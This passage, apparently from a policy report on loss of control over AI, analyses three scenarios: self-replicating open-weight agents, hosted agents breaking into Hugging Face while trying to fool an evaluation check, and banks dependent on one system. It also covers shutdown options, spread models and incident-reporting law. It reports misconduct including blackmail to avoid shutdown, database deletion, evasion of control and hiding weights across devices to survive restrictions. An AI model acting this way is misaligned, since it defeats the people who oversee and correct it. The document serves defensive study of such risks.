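WannaCry had a worldwide kill switch only because its creators had built one in, perhaps by mistake. Where no such switch exists, people have to use the ordinary points of control. The table shows how widely each one applies and what it would do in Case A, Case B (hosted agents acting outside their permissions) and Case C (thousands of banks licensing the same system).

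| Who holds the point of control | Reach | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All users of a hosted model, in every country, but no downloaded copies | No effect | Stops the agents unless they switch to another model | Stops every bank if the provider hosts the system; otherwise ends only licences and updates |
| Cloud host | The machines it rents out | Removes the copies it can find there | Stops the agents' programs until someone restarts them on another host | Stops the banks that rent from it |
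| Payment firms and currency issuers | The accounts and coins they administer | Stops copies that pay rent, but not those on hijacked machines | Little effect, since the agents don't pay their own way | Blocks licence fees, while the software keeps running |
| Network operators | Their own lines, or a whole country's if the state orders it | Slows spread and separates groups of copies, which keep running | Cuts the agents off from the model or their targets | Cuts off a hosted system, along with much of the banks' other business |
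| Chipmakers and the states that license their sales | New chips, worldwide | Limits growth over years | No quick effect | No quick effect |
| Power companies | The area they supply | Stops every machine there, including everyone else's | Stops the agents if the model's data centre is in the area | Stops the banks too |

A provider's switch works in every country at once, but someone has to know when to use it. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write that whoever oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. These are often split between firms. In Case B, the provider may have the power to stop the agents while only the operator has the records that show something is wrong.

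The largest cloud hosts can close a customer's account on several continents at once, but they have difficulty telling an agent from an ordinary customer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strict identity checks at cloud hosts, financial services and online work platforms to make it hard for an escaped agent to rent machines or earn money. An agent could still pay a person to pass the check, or use a host in a country that doesn't require one.

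Payment controls can also cross borders. In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze about $75,000 held at the sanctioned addresses. But the service's programs kept running on the Ethereum blockchain, which Circle did not control.

States have often cut their own networks. In January 2011 the Egyptian government had the country's internet providers disconnect nearly all their customers for five days. The OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million. A similar order in Case A would stop copies from entering or leaving the country. Copies already inside would still run, and could spread through any office network that stayed up.

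Cutting the power stops the copies themselves, at least until the power returns. This works best for a single data centre, though someone also has to shut off the backup generators. If the copies are on household devices, cutting the power means blacking out homes.

### What cleaning up achieved against Conficker

Computer worms show what happens when each owner cleans their own machines. Conficker, which infected millions of machines, appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. From December it also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so it could infect even computers with the fix.

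Its creators planned to control these computers through new web addresses that the worm generated every day. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that administer internet names formed a group to register or block the addresses first. Early versions generated 250 addresses a day, but a later version generated 50,000 across more than a hundred national and other domains, so the group needed help from registries around the world. The group largely succeeded, and the creators eventually abandoned the worm.

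Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group had cut them off from the worm's operators. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers could see no effect on the rate of cleanup. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that removing a worm nobody controlled was not worth the effort.

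Local containment of Conficker worked for companies that installed the fix, used strong passwords, stopped USB drives from starting programs automatically and cleaned their machines. Global containment also worked, because a coordinated group controlled something the whole worm depended on. But local cleaning did not eradicate the worm, even once nobody was improving it.

Agents in Case A would be harder to contain this way because they carry their own model and can decide what to do next, whereas Conficker did little without orders. Blocking addresses would work better against agents that rely on a remote model, such as the small programs that the Toronto researchers' prototype placed on cameras and other weak devices.

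Sometimes one party has the technical means to clean infected machines everywhere but not the legal authority. In 2023 the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address that infected computers contacted for commands. The computers carried PlugX, a spying program that had spread by USB stick, and Sekoia could have sent a command to delete it. Because this would have altered other people's computers in many countries, the firm left the decision to each country's authorities. The FBI obtained court warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,250 computers, all of them in the United States.

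### A two-region example

An invented example shows how much depends on the regions that do little. Suppose copies of an agent run in two regions. Region 1 has good defenders, so the number of copies there would shrink by 30% a week if none arrived from outside. In region 2 they grow by 10% a week. The copies in each region also set up new copies in the other, equal to 5% of their own number each week. Then

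region 1 next week = 0.70 × region 1 + 0.05 × region 2

region 2 next week = 1.10 × region 2 + 0.05 × region 1

The table starts with 1,000 copies in each region and compares this with a world in which the regions don't seed each other.

| Week | Region 1, with seeding | Region 2, with seeding | Region 1, no seeding | Region 2, no seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
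| 5 | 364 | 1,815 | 168 | 1,611 |
| 10 | 396 | 3,031 | 28 | 2,594 |
| 20 | 1,025 | 8,322 | 1 | 6,727 |

With seeding, the number of copies in region 1 falls for seven weeks, and the defenders there seem to be winning. The number then rises, and by week 20 it is higher than at the start, even though the defenders have worked just as hard the whole time. In the long run the whole population grows by about 10.6% a week, and region 1 has about 12% as many copies as region 2.

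Doubling removal in region 1, so that copies there would shrink by 60% a week without new arrivals, would reduce their number to about 7% of region 2's. But the total across both regions would still grow by 10.4% a week. Region 1 would do better to block arrivals. If it blocked nine in ten, its number of copies would settle at about 1.2% of region 2's, and if it blocked them all, it would eventually have none. In either case, the number in region 2 would still grow by about 10% a week.

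The whole population shrinks only if region 2 would decline by more than about 0.8% a week without arrivals from region 1. At that threshold, region 1 has a sixth as many copies as region 2, because weekly arrivals equal to 5% of region 2's number balance weekly losses of 30% of region 1's own. Region 1 then sends back 5% of its copies each week, or about 0.8% of region 2's number, and region 2 has to remove these on top of its own growth. If region 2 declined by 1% a week without those arrivals, only just past that threshold, the whole population would take about eight years to halve.

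Local containment can protect one place even if it fails elsewhere, but eradication has to succeed everywhere. A country with good defences may gain more by paying for removal abroad than by further improving its own defences. Rich countries already fund polio vaccination in Pakistan and Afghanistan, where the wild virus has never stopped circulating.

The example assumes constant rates and independent copies. If the agents need to cooperate to grow, a group below a critical size would dwindle on its own, so region 2's defenders would not have to find every copy. Dormant copies make containment harder, because they can restart the population after both regions appear clear.

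### RAND's three global options

A government that can't rely on the weakest region might look for a measure that works everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines three such measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. It considers an extreme scenario in which an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe for humanity and the US government.

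The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics far below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. Each explosion also produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

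The power grid is more exposed than the computers, so the attack might damage people's ability to respond more than it damages the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but the internet has few central parts to attack. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

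- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and an AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the easiest of the three to attempt. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had stored the numbers would not need the names.
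- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private lines and connections within countries would remain.

Payments, traffic control and many industrial systems rely on the internet, so shutting it down would cause great harm even if the shutdown only partly worked. At best it would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would then have to find the remaining copies without using the internet to organise the search.

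The third option is to release other AI programs. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. A hunter program under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, while one under looser control might become a threat itself. Hunter programs would have one advantage, since people could give them whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. Vermeer considers both kinds of program more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

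Vermeer also suggests combining the options, for example by releasing hunters and then shutting down the internet. The order would matter, because hunters that travel over the internet can't reach new machines once it is off.

These findings are strong evidence against relying on one country to act everywhere at once. They are weaker evidence about whether people could stop a distributed AI system by other means, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting the power to data centres. Vermeer recommends preparing local, regional and national responses that governments can coordinate quickly. In its early months, a population of agents like Case A's might do little more than steal computing power, and all three global options would then cause far more harm than the agents.

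### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher addresses this problem of proportion by ranking what an AI system needs to operate worldwide, which the paper calls its survival dependencies. These are data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, listed roughly from least to most harmful for people to lose. Responders should therefore start with the data centres and turn to the power supply last.

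The list includes robots and factories because the paper covers AI systems that could build, repair and power their machines without people. Present-day agents depend on people for this, so in Case A data centres, networks and electricity matter most, along with the household devices that some copies may be using.

The measures fall into three classes of severity, and each class differs depending on whether an AI system is working against human control or the problem is accidental.

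| Class | Scale of the measures | Against an AI system that resists | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending in other AI | Automatic kill switches, required human approval |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Shutdowns ordered by a regulator, dividing national networks |
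| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

A government should move up a class when the incident is doing about as much damage as the next class of measures would do. This rule is sensible, but it is based only on present damage. In Case A, early removal may take little effort while the damage is still small, and a government that waited until the harm justified Class 1 would face a much larger population.

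For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading on American stock exchanges for 15 minutes, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Breakers should also fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the system instead of leaving it running.

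Under the proposal, officials would respond to an AI system that resists by taking increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher level. They would keep every step in place until they had checked that the threat was gone, because lifting the restrictions too early would restore the conditions that let the system spread. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has split its weights among household devices and left behind a small program to read the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the system.

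Case B mostly needs Class 0 measures, because one provider can stop the agents. A breaker might have helped in July by halting the ExploitGym runs when agents reached the internet, without waiting for staff to decide that it was serious.

Case A resembles what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm of replicating agents, which are modestly capable individually but hard to remove as a group. Class 1 measures work only if the agents depend on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and agents running on household devices may not. Some copies would survive each step, so escalation is better suited to containing a swarm than breakers are.

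Breakers are a poor fit for Case C. A breaker trips when something changes fast, and banks that come to rely on a system over ten years may never set it off. If it did trip, it would cause the same disruption that keeps the banks from switching the system off.

### The argument that no global switch exists

People who think nobody could stop a widespread AI system usually argue along these lines:

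1. Its copies run on machines that belong to many people in many countries.
2. No single party has both the legal power and the technical means to stop all those machines.
3. The parties that could each stop some of them will not act together soon enough.
4. The surviving copies can spread again.

If all four claims are true, the population persists whatever any one party does. But there is a serious objection to each, and the objections are stronger for some kinds of agent than for others.

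The usual answer to the claim about scattered machines is that computing power is expensive and concentrated. The most capable models need hardware that few places have, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world's cloud market. Barnett and colleagues say shutting down an AI system is technically fairly simple if it runs only in data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers, and think even finding it might be impossible.

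Concentration is therefore a good reply for large models but a weak one for small models. The Anthropic researchers who spread a model across $55 television boxes expect small models to be able to replicate on such devices soon. A shutdown limited to data centres might leave only slow, less capable copies. This would not eradicate the model, but the remaining copies could do less harm.

A few dozen advanced factories make the chips that leading AI systems need, so a state that controls sales of these chips can set conditions on data centres abroad. The claim that no party has power over all the machines overlooks this control. The United States extended this kind of control on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the new rule says it is meant to stop foreign customers from evading limits on chip shipments by using chips remotely in other countries (BIS, 2026).

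*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the rule. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips covered by US rules, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already supplied such companies has 90 days to get a licence to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

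This shows that one state can influence data centres far outside its borders, but the rule falls far short of a way to shut down Case A. It applies above 12 million units of processing performance at one data centre or a linked group, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Copies that rent one or two chips each from many hosts would stay far below that threshold. The rule also targets customers with a headquarters, which a self-funding agent lacks. It tightens control over hardware, but Morrison Foerster adds that it also abolished the export category for model weights.

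A government could write a rule to address escaped agents. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking chip shipments and monitoring data centres as technically ready today. They give their lowest readiness rating to controls built into chips and to monitoring consumer computers, because these measures lack working prototypes or a clear design. Limits on new chips also wouldn't affect chips already in use, which could run agents for years.

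The argument is probably weakest in claiming that the authorities won't act together. Having many owners does not make a system uncontrollable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can still stop a distributed system if they can isolate its parts, monitor it and agree in advance on who authorises a shutdown. The group that contained the Conficker worm had no power over the world's computers, but enough domain registries cooperated to cut the worm off from its authors.

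Responding quickly is the harder part. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Until officials know who is responsible, they may not know whether to ask Beijing for help or threaten it. Many participants also thought that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but in their scenario the agents had already spread widely, so this is a judgement about acting late.

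Advance agreements would reduce some of this delay. Cloud hosts could agree to share the signs they use to recognise an agent's copies, and governments could decide beforehand which official may order a shutdown and whom to call abroad. Gruetzemacher notes that no country could manage a large incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

The claim about regrowth is true only under certain conditions. If every copy gets in through the same security flaw and most owners fix it, surviving copies may find few machines to take over. They may also be too few to reach a critical size. An agent that can find new flaws, or a person who releases a stored copy, could restart the spread. Authorities would therefore need to keep watching after the last known copy was gone, as health officials do after an epidemic.

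Together, the replies make a permanent, harmful population in Case A less inevitable than the argument suggests, but they depend on preparations that governments have mostly not made. The argument fails for Case B while the agents still need one provider's model, because that provider can cut them off worldwide. The third claim is the one that matters in Case C, since every copy is easy to find and has an owner who could remove it. One country's regulator could order its banks to stop using the system, and no copies would spread back in from abroad. But those banks would then compete with foreign banks that still use it, and might soon press the regulator to allow it again.

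## Arguments over whether the standard threat models fit

Case A (an open-weight agent spreading across many machines), Case B (hosted agents exceeding their permissions) and Case C (banks that all depend on one system) differ greatly in who could stop the AI system. The standard threat models may already cover all three cases, may need some amendment, or may point people in the wrong direction. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, but each rests on checkable premises.

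### Why the standard models might already fit

Someone who thinks nothing needs changing could argue as follows:

1. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.
2. In a spreading population, each new copy runs on a computer that its developer or operator does not control, so each new copy is an escape.
3. A spreading population is therefore an escape repeated many times, and removing it would be extremely costly.
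4. Whatever makes one escape less likely also makes many escapes less likely.
5. So defenders need more of the defences they already have, not a different threat model.

The definition in the opening premise is close to the 2026 wording in the *International AI Safety Report*, and that wording does not mention the number of copies. The claim that each copy is an escape is true of much of Case A. For example, a copy that the agent installs on a hijacked laptop has escaped. But a copy on a rented server has not escaped as long as the operator can still log in and delete it, and nothing escapes when somebody downloads open weights.

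The claim about defences is true but less useful than it sounds. Suppose one developer holds a model that has a 1% chance of escaping each year. Security that halves this chance is worth having. Now suppose 1,000 people each run an open-weight agent, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting it spread. The chance that at least one agent spreads within a year is 99.996%. Halving each person's risk lowers this only to 99.3%. With so many possible starting points, defenders gain more by removing copies faster than by trying to prevent the first escape.

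The most serious objection is that this view leaves Case C unmonitored. None of the banks' copies has escaped, so people who watch for escapes will see nothing wrong.

A defender of the standard models can reply that loss of control doesn't have to cover everything that might go wrong with AI, and that others already supervise banks. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave the important ones. This reply is good for banks, which are among the most closely supervised firms, but weaker for schools or small manufacturers, which have no comparable supervisor. And a plan for leaving one supplier may just be a plan for moving to another, which doesn't help if all the suppliers' systems share a fault.

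### Amending the models

The argument for amendment starts from what people want a threat model for:

1. A useful threat model helps people judge whether they could still stop an AI system, and how bad it would be if they couldn't.
2. The standard scenarios do this only for a system that causes a catastrophe, works against people and has one developer in charge of it.
3. None of these restrictions is necessary. People can grade severity, leave motives aside and ask what each party controls.
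4. The amended model covers all three cases and still separates urgent events from trivial ones.

The idea of control held by many parties comes from safety engineering. Sourbut's *Engineering a Safer World* (2026) applies to AI the ideas in a book of the same name by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT. On this approach, safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines, and a disaster never has a single root cause. The team that runs an AI agent answers to the company's management, which answers to regulators, courts and the public. If the agent causes a disaster, any of them might have prevented it.

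Each of these controllers has to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. A regulator might have plenty of data and strong legal powers but too few analysts to make sense of the data. Lobbyists might also persuade it not to use its powers. Replication makes sensing and acting harder, because a copy on somebody else's machine doesn't appear in the deployer's logs, and stopping one copy leaves the others running.

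This describes Case A without any claim about what the agents want. It also shows where the other two cases differ. When OpenAI's staff let the test run continue in June, sensing had worked, but understanding and deciding had failed. Case C lacks a controller one level up.

Sourbut adds that AI differs from most technology because it can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. For example, once agents do most of a company's research, fewer employees are left to notice and report wrongdoing. On this view, loss of control usually starts with a breach at one level and then escalates, even if one can identify a moment of no return afterwards. The approach is good for finding weak points, but a government can't use it to tell how close that moment is.

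The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a helpful distinction between global and local vulnerability in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. In his terms, humanity is in a global vulnerability condition if it stays in charge only because it succeeds in restricting what AI systems can do, or because systems with a real chance of taking power choose not to. The vulnerability is local if a failure would cause some harm but no serious risk of a full-scale loss of control. Carlsmith also asks whether one AI system could do the damage or several would have to, whether they would need to coordinate, and whether an attempt would almost certainly succeed or only might.

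These questions are a better guide to Case A than Apollo Research's graph because they concern what would happen if safeguards failed, rather than how much damage AI has done so far.

Stix and colleagues describe a similar "state of vulnerability" in the same study as the graph. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so aligning AI systems would not end the danger.

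Leaving motives aside is harder than the argument implies, because Carlsmith's account is about AI systems that make plans, care about outcomes over a fairly long period and find it worthwhile to seek power. The banks' system does not seek power, and agents that copy themselves because a user told them to may not either. One can borrow the distinctions between local and global and between one system and many, but not the explanation of why the systems would act.

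Carlsmith also points out that a threat model with many AI systems requires more explanation. If the systems act together, its proponents must explain why all of them are misaligned, how they coordinate, and why they prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people. If they act separately, its proponents must explain why all the systems go rogue before people have dealt with the first few. Copies of the same weights probably share the same faults, which makes some of this easier to explain. A population descended from several companies' models would need a fuller explanation.

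The main worry about amendment is that it would produce too many false alarms, which is also the worry Stix and colleagues raise about broad definitions. The number of alarms could be large. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that searched more than 183,000 published transcripts of conversations with AI. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, or nearly four a day. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, but the count alone can't show whether AI systems were behaving worse or people were using them more and posting more transcripts.

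Experience in aviation suggests that a broad concept does little harm if somebody sorts incident reports before they reach a minister. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA around 100,000 confidential reports a year about mistakes and near misses. Nobody confuses these with crashes, which different investigators handle. But aviation has had this reporting system since 1976, and people who study AI incidents have not yet agreed on how to sort them.

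### Why the standard models might mislead

A more radical critic could argue:

1. People who rely on the standard scenarios watch for a moment of break-out, look for one culprit and plan for one decisive response.
2. Most real losses of control will be slow, involve many systems and organisations, and result partly from people's own choices.
3. People who expect the wrong kind of event overlook the right kind.
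4. So the standard models do harm, and slow spread and dependence need threat models of their own.

The claim about what people watch for fits some plans better than it fits the definitions, most of which require no break-out. It is also out of date for some newer threat models. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that lets an AI system manage military supplies. The system reroutes them according to its own assessment of threats and gives plausible explanations when anyone asks. After six months, officers can hardly override it without disrupting operations, even though it has not broken out and has only the access the ministry gave it.

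The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, which summarises a podcast conversation with the founders of Gladstone AI, makes a strong version of the claim that losses of control will mostly be slow. It ranks sudden takeovers among the least likely scenarios and predicts a "soft surrender", in which people hand over decisions because it is convenient or profitable.

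But most of the paper's evidence shows only that AI systems can misbehave abruptly. It cites a test in which Claude blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of trials to avoid being shut down, and a coding agent that deleted a company's database. These examples don't show that people will slowly give up control, let alone that this is the more likely path.

The description "slow, plural and partly chosen" fits Case C well. It partly fits Case A, where the spread involves many machines and may take months, but the machines' owners don't choose it. It fits Case B badly, because the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted only about three days.

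Defenders of the standard models have a strong objection, which is that governments have less time to respond to a break-out than to dependence on AI. A government that ignores dependence for two years makes its position worse but can still start work afterwards, whereas it may miss its best chance to remove a fast-spreading agent if it waits two months. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, if AI capabilities rise extremely fast, the first superintelligent agent could overpower everyone else. If attention is scarce, a break-out may deserve most of it even if it is less likely.

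The critic can answer that gradual changes affect how bad a sudden event becomes. For example, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet two months before they broke into another company. Dependence on AI systems also makes an emergency shutdown more disruptive. This answer is convincing, but it supports watching for both gradual changes and sudden events rather than dropping the standard models.

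A better reason for keeping separate threat models is that different people have to use them. Security teams find and clean hijacked machines, bank supervisors oversee bank licences, and neither group can do the other's job.

### Which events companies must report

Lawmakers have to choose between these views, at least implicitly, when they decide which events companies must report. California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

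- Someone gains access to the weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophe occurs, meaning that "a single incident" kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
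- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The law doesn't define loss of control, so a developer has to decide what the term means before deciding whether to report.

In the EU, the equivalent rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice. Companies that sign it promise to report incidents sooner, and to report less severe ones. They have two days to report that their model led, directly or indirectly, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If a model copies out its own weights, that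 counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Applied to the three cases, the two sets of rules work out roughly like this:

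| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: copies of an open-weight agent on many machines | Missed, unless someone is hurt or a single incident costs over $1 billion | Probably caught within five days of the developer learning of it, if the developer has signed and the model is large enough |
| Case B: hosted agents acting outside their permissions | Missed in July; caught if someone is hurt or the agents' deception shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Probably caught within five days |
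| Case C: thousands of banks that depend on one system | Missed | No incident to report, but the developer may have to revise its risk assessment |

Case A depends heavily on what counts as a single incident. If the agents cost 600,000 machine owners $2,000 each, the total is $1.2 billion, but the developer's lawyers could argue that these are 600,000 separate incidents.

Smaller models, the most likely to run on household devices, may fall outside both sets of rules, which would leave their developers with no duty to report anything. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 26 billion parameters, the size Anthropic's researchers spread across television boxes, would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if its developer trained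 it on 20 trillion tokens. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

Some of the Code's duties also end while copies are still running. The developer's market monitoring duty ends when it withdraws the model from the market, but withdrawal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The developer must also send an update at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved. But an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, including against the systemic risk, even if some copies remain.

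*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, quotes Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office as saying that the break-in in Case B "did not meet the threshold" under California's law. The break-in injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused damage near $1 billion. The law's provision on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents spent days trying to fool a check that they believed OpenAI would run. But they were trying to pass a test, and it is debatable whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

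The same incident looks much more serious on the warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Level 4, the second highest, includes cases where three or more warning signs appear together, an AI system strategically conceals something, and measurable harm occurs. The July incident arguably had all of these features, but not the widespread incidents in ordinary use that the level also mentions.

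Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls the gap a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen the law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

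The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. But *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, harm to health or property, and disrupted infrastructure, but doesn't mention cyberattacks as such. A company that didn't want to report the break-in could therefore argue that it didn't have to.

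Case C could end in a banking crisis without anyone having to file a report in California, because the system would have assessed loans as the banks asked, without attacking anybody or evading control. The EU Code addresses such a case slightly better. Its list of risk sources includes the number of business users, and a developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office if a model's use has changed so much that the developer's reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. But the Code covers only companies that provide models, so the banks don't have to report anything under it, even though they know far better how hard it would be to stop using the system.

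California's next review may help more with Case A than with the other two cases. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. Changing them could extend the law to smaller models. The law does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the July break-in.

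### Which warning signs people watch

The choice of threat model also affects what investigators look for. For an escaping agent, Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected connections between servers, copies appearing at new hosts, unusual cloud bills and cryptocurrency wallets whose activity doesn't resemble a person's. These signs are less useful for an agent that an organisation has deployed itself, because all its access is authorised. Better signs are spending that shifts towards fewer suppliers, budgets that drift from the organisation's stated strategy, and contract changes that widen the system's role step by step.

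The experts interviewed were most confident in monitoring network traffic to the few companies whose computers run the leading models. This would work well in Case B, where an agent must send the provider a request for every step it takes. It would mostly fail in Case A, because copies that carry their own weights don't need to contact a provider, so outsiders can see less as more agents run on local machines.

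In Case C, a supervisor who checks for signs of slow drift could still miss the problem. Those signs might reveal one bank that has handed over too much, but each bank's records could look normal even when none of them can practically stop using the model. The supervisor would have to combine information from across the banks, such as how many use the same model and how many still employ people who can assess loans without it.

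### Which response people prepare

Guarding the weights, the usual preparation for an escape, is money well spent on hosted models and largely wasted on open-weight ones.

Stix and colleagues recommend precautions that don't depend on knowing whether an AI system is misaligned or merely faulty. They say an organisation should consider, before deploying a system, how much is at stake, which tools and resources the system can reach, and what it may do with them. A bank could let the system recommend large loans but require a person to approve them. This would limit the damage from a mistake and keep some staff in practice, but it would do little about Case A, where the criminal who runs an agent decides what the agent may do.

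The cases also differ in whether those who pay for the preparations get the benefit. OpenAI has an obvious reason to build a tool that stops its own agents, since it suffers if they attack somebody again. A bank that keeps spare loan officers bears the whole cost but shares the benefit of a safer financial system with every other bank. A cloud host that searches hard for copies of an agent has a similar problem, because the copies it removes may reappear at a competitor. Preparations for Cases A and C are therefore likely to be inadequate unless governments require them or help pay for them.
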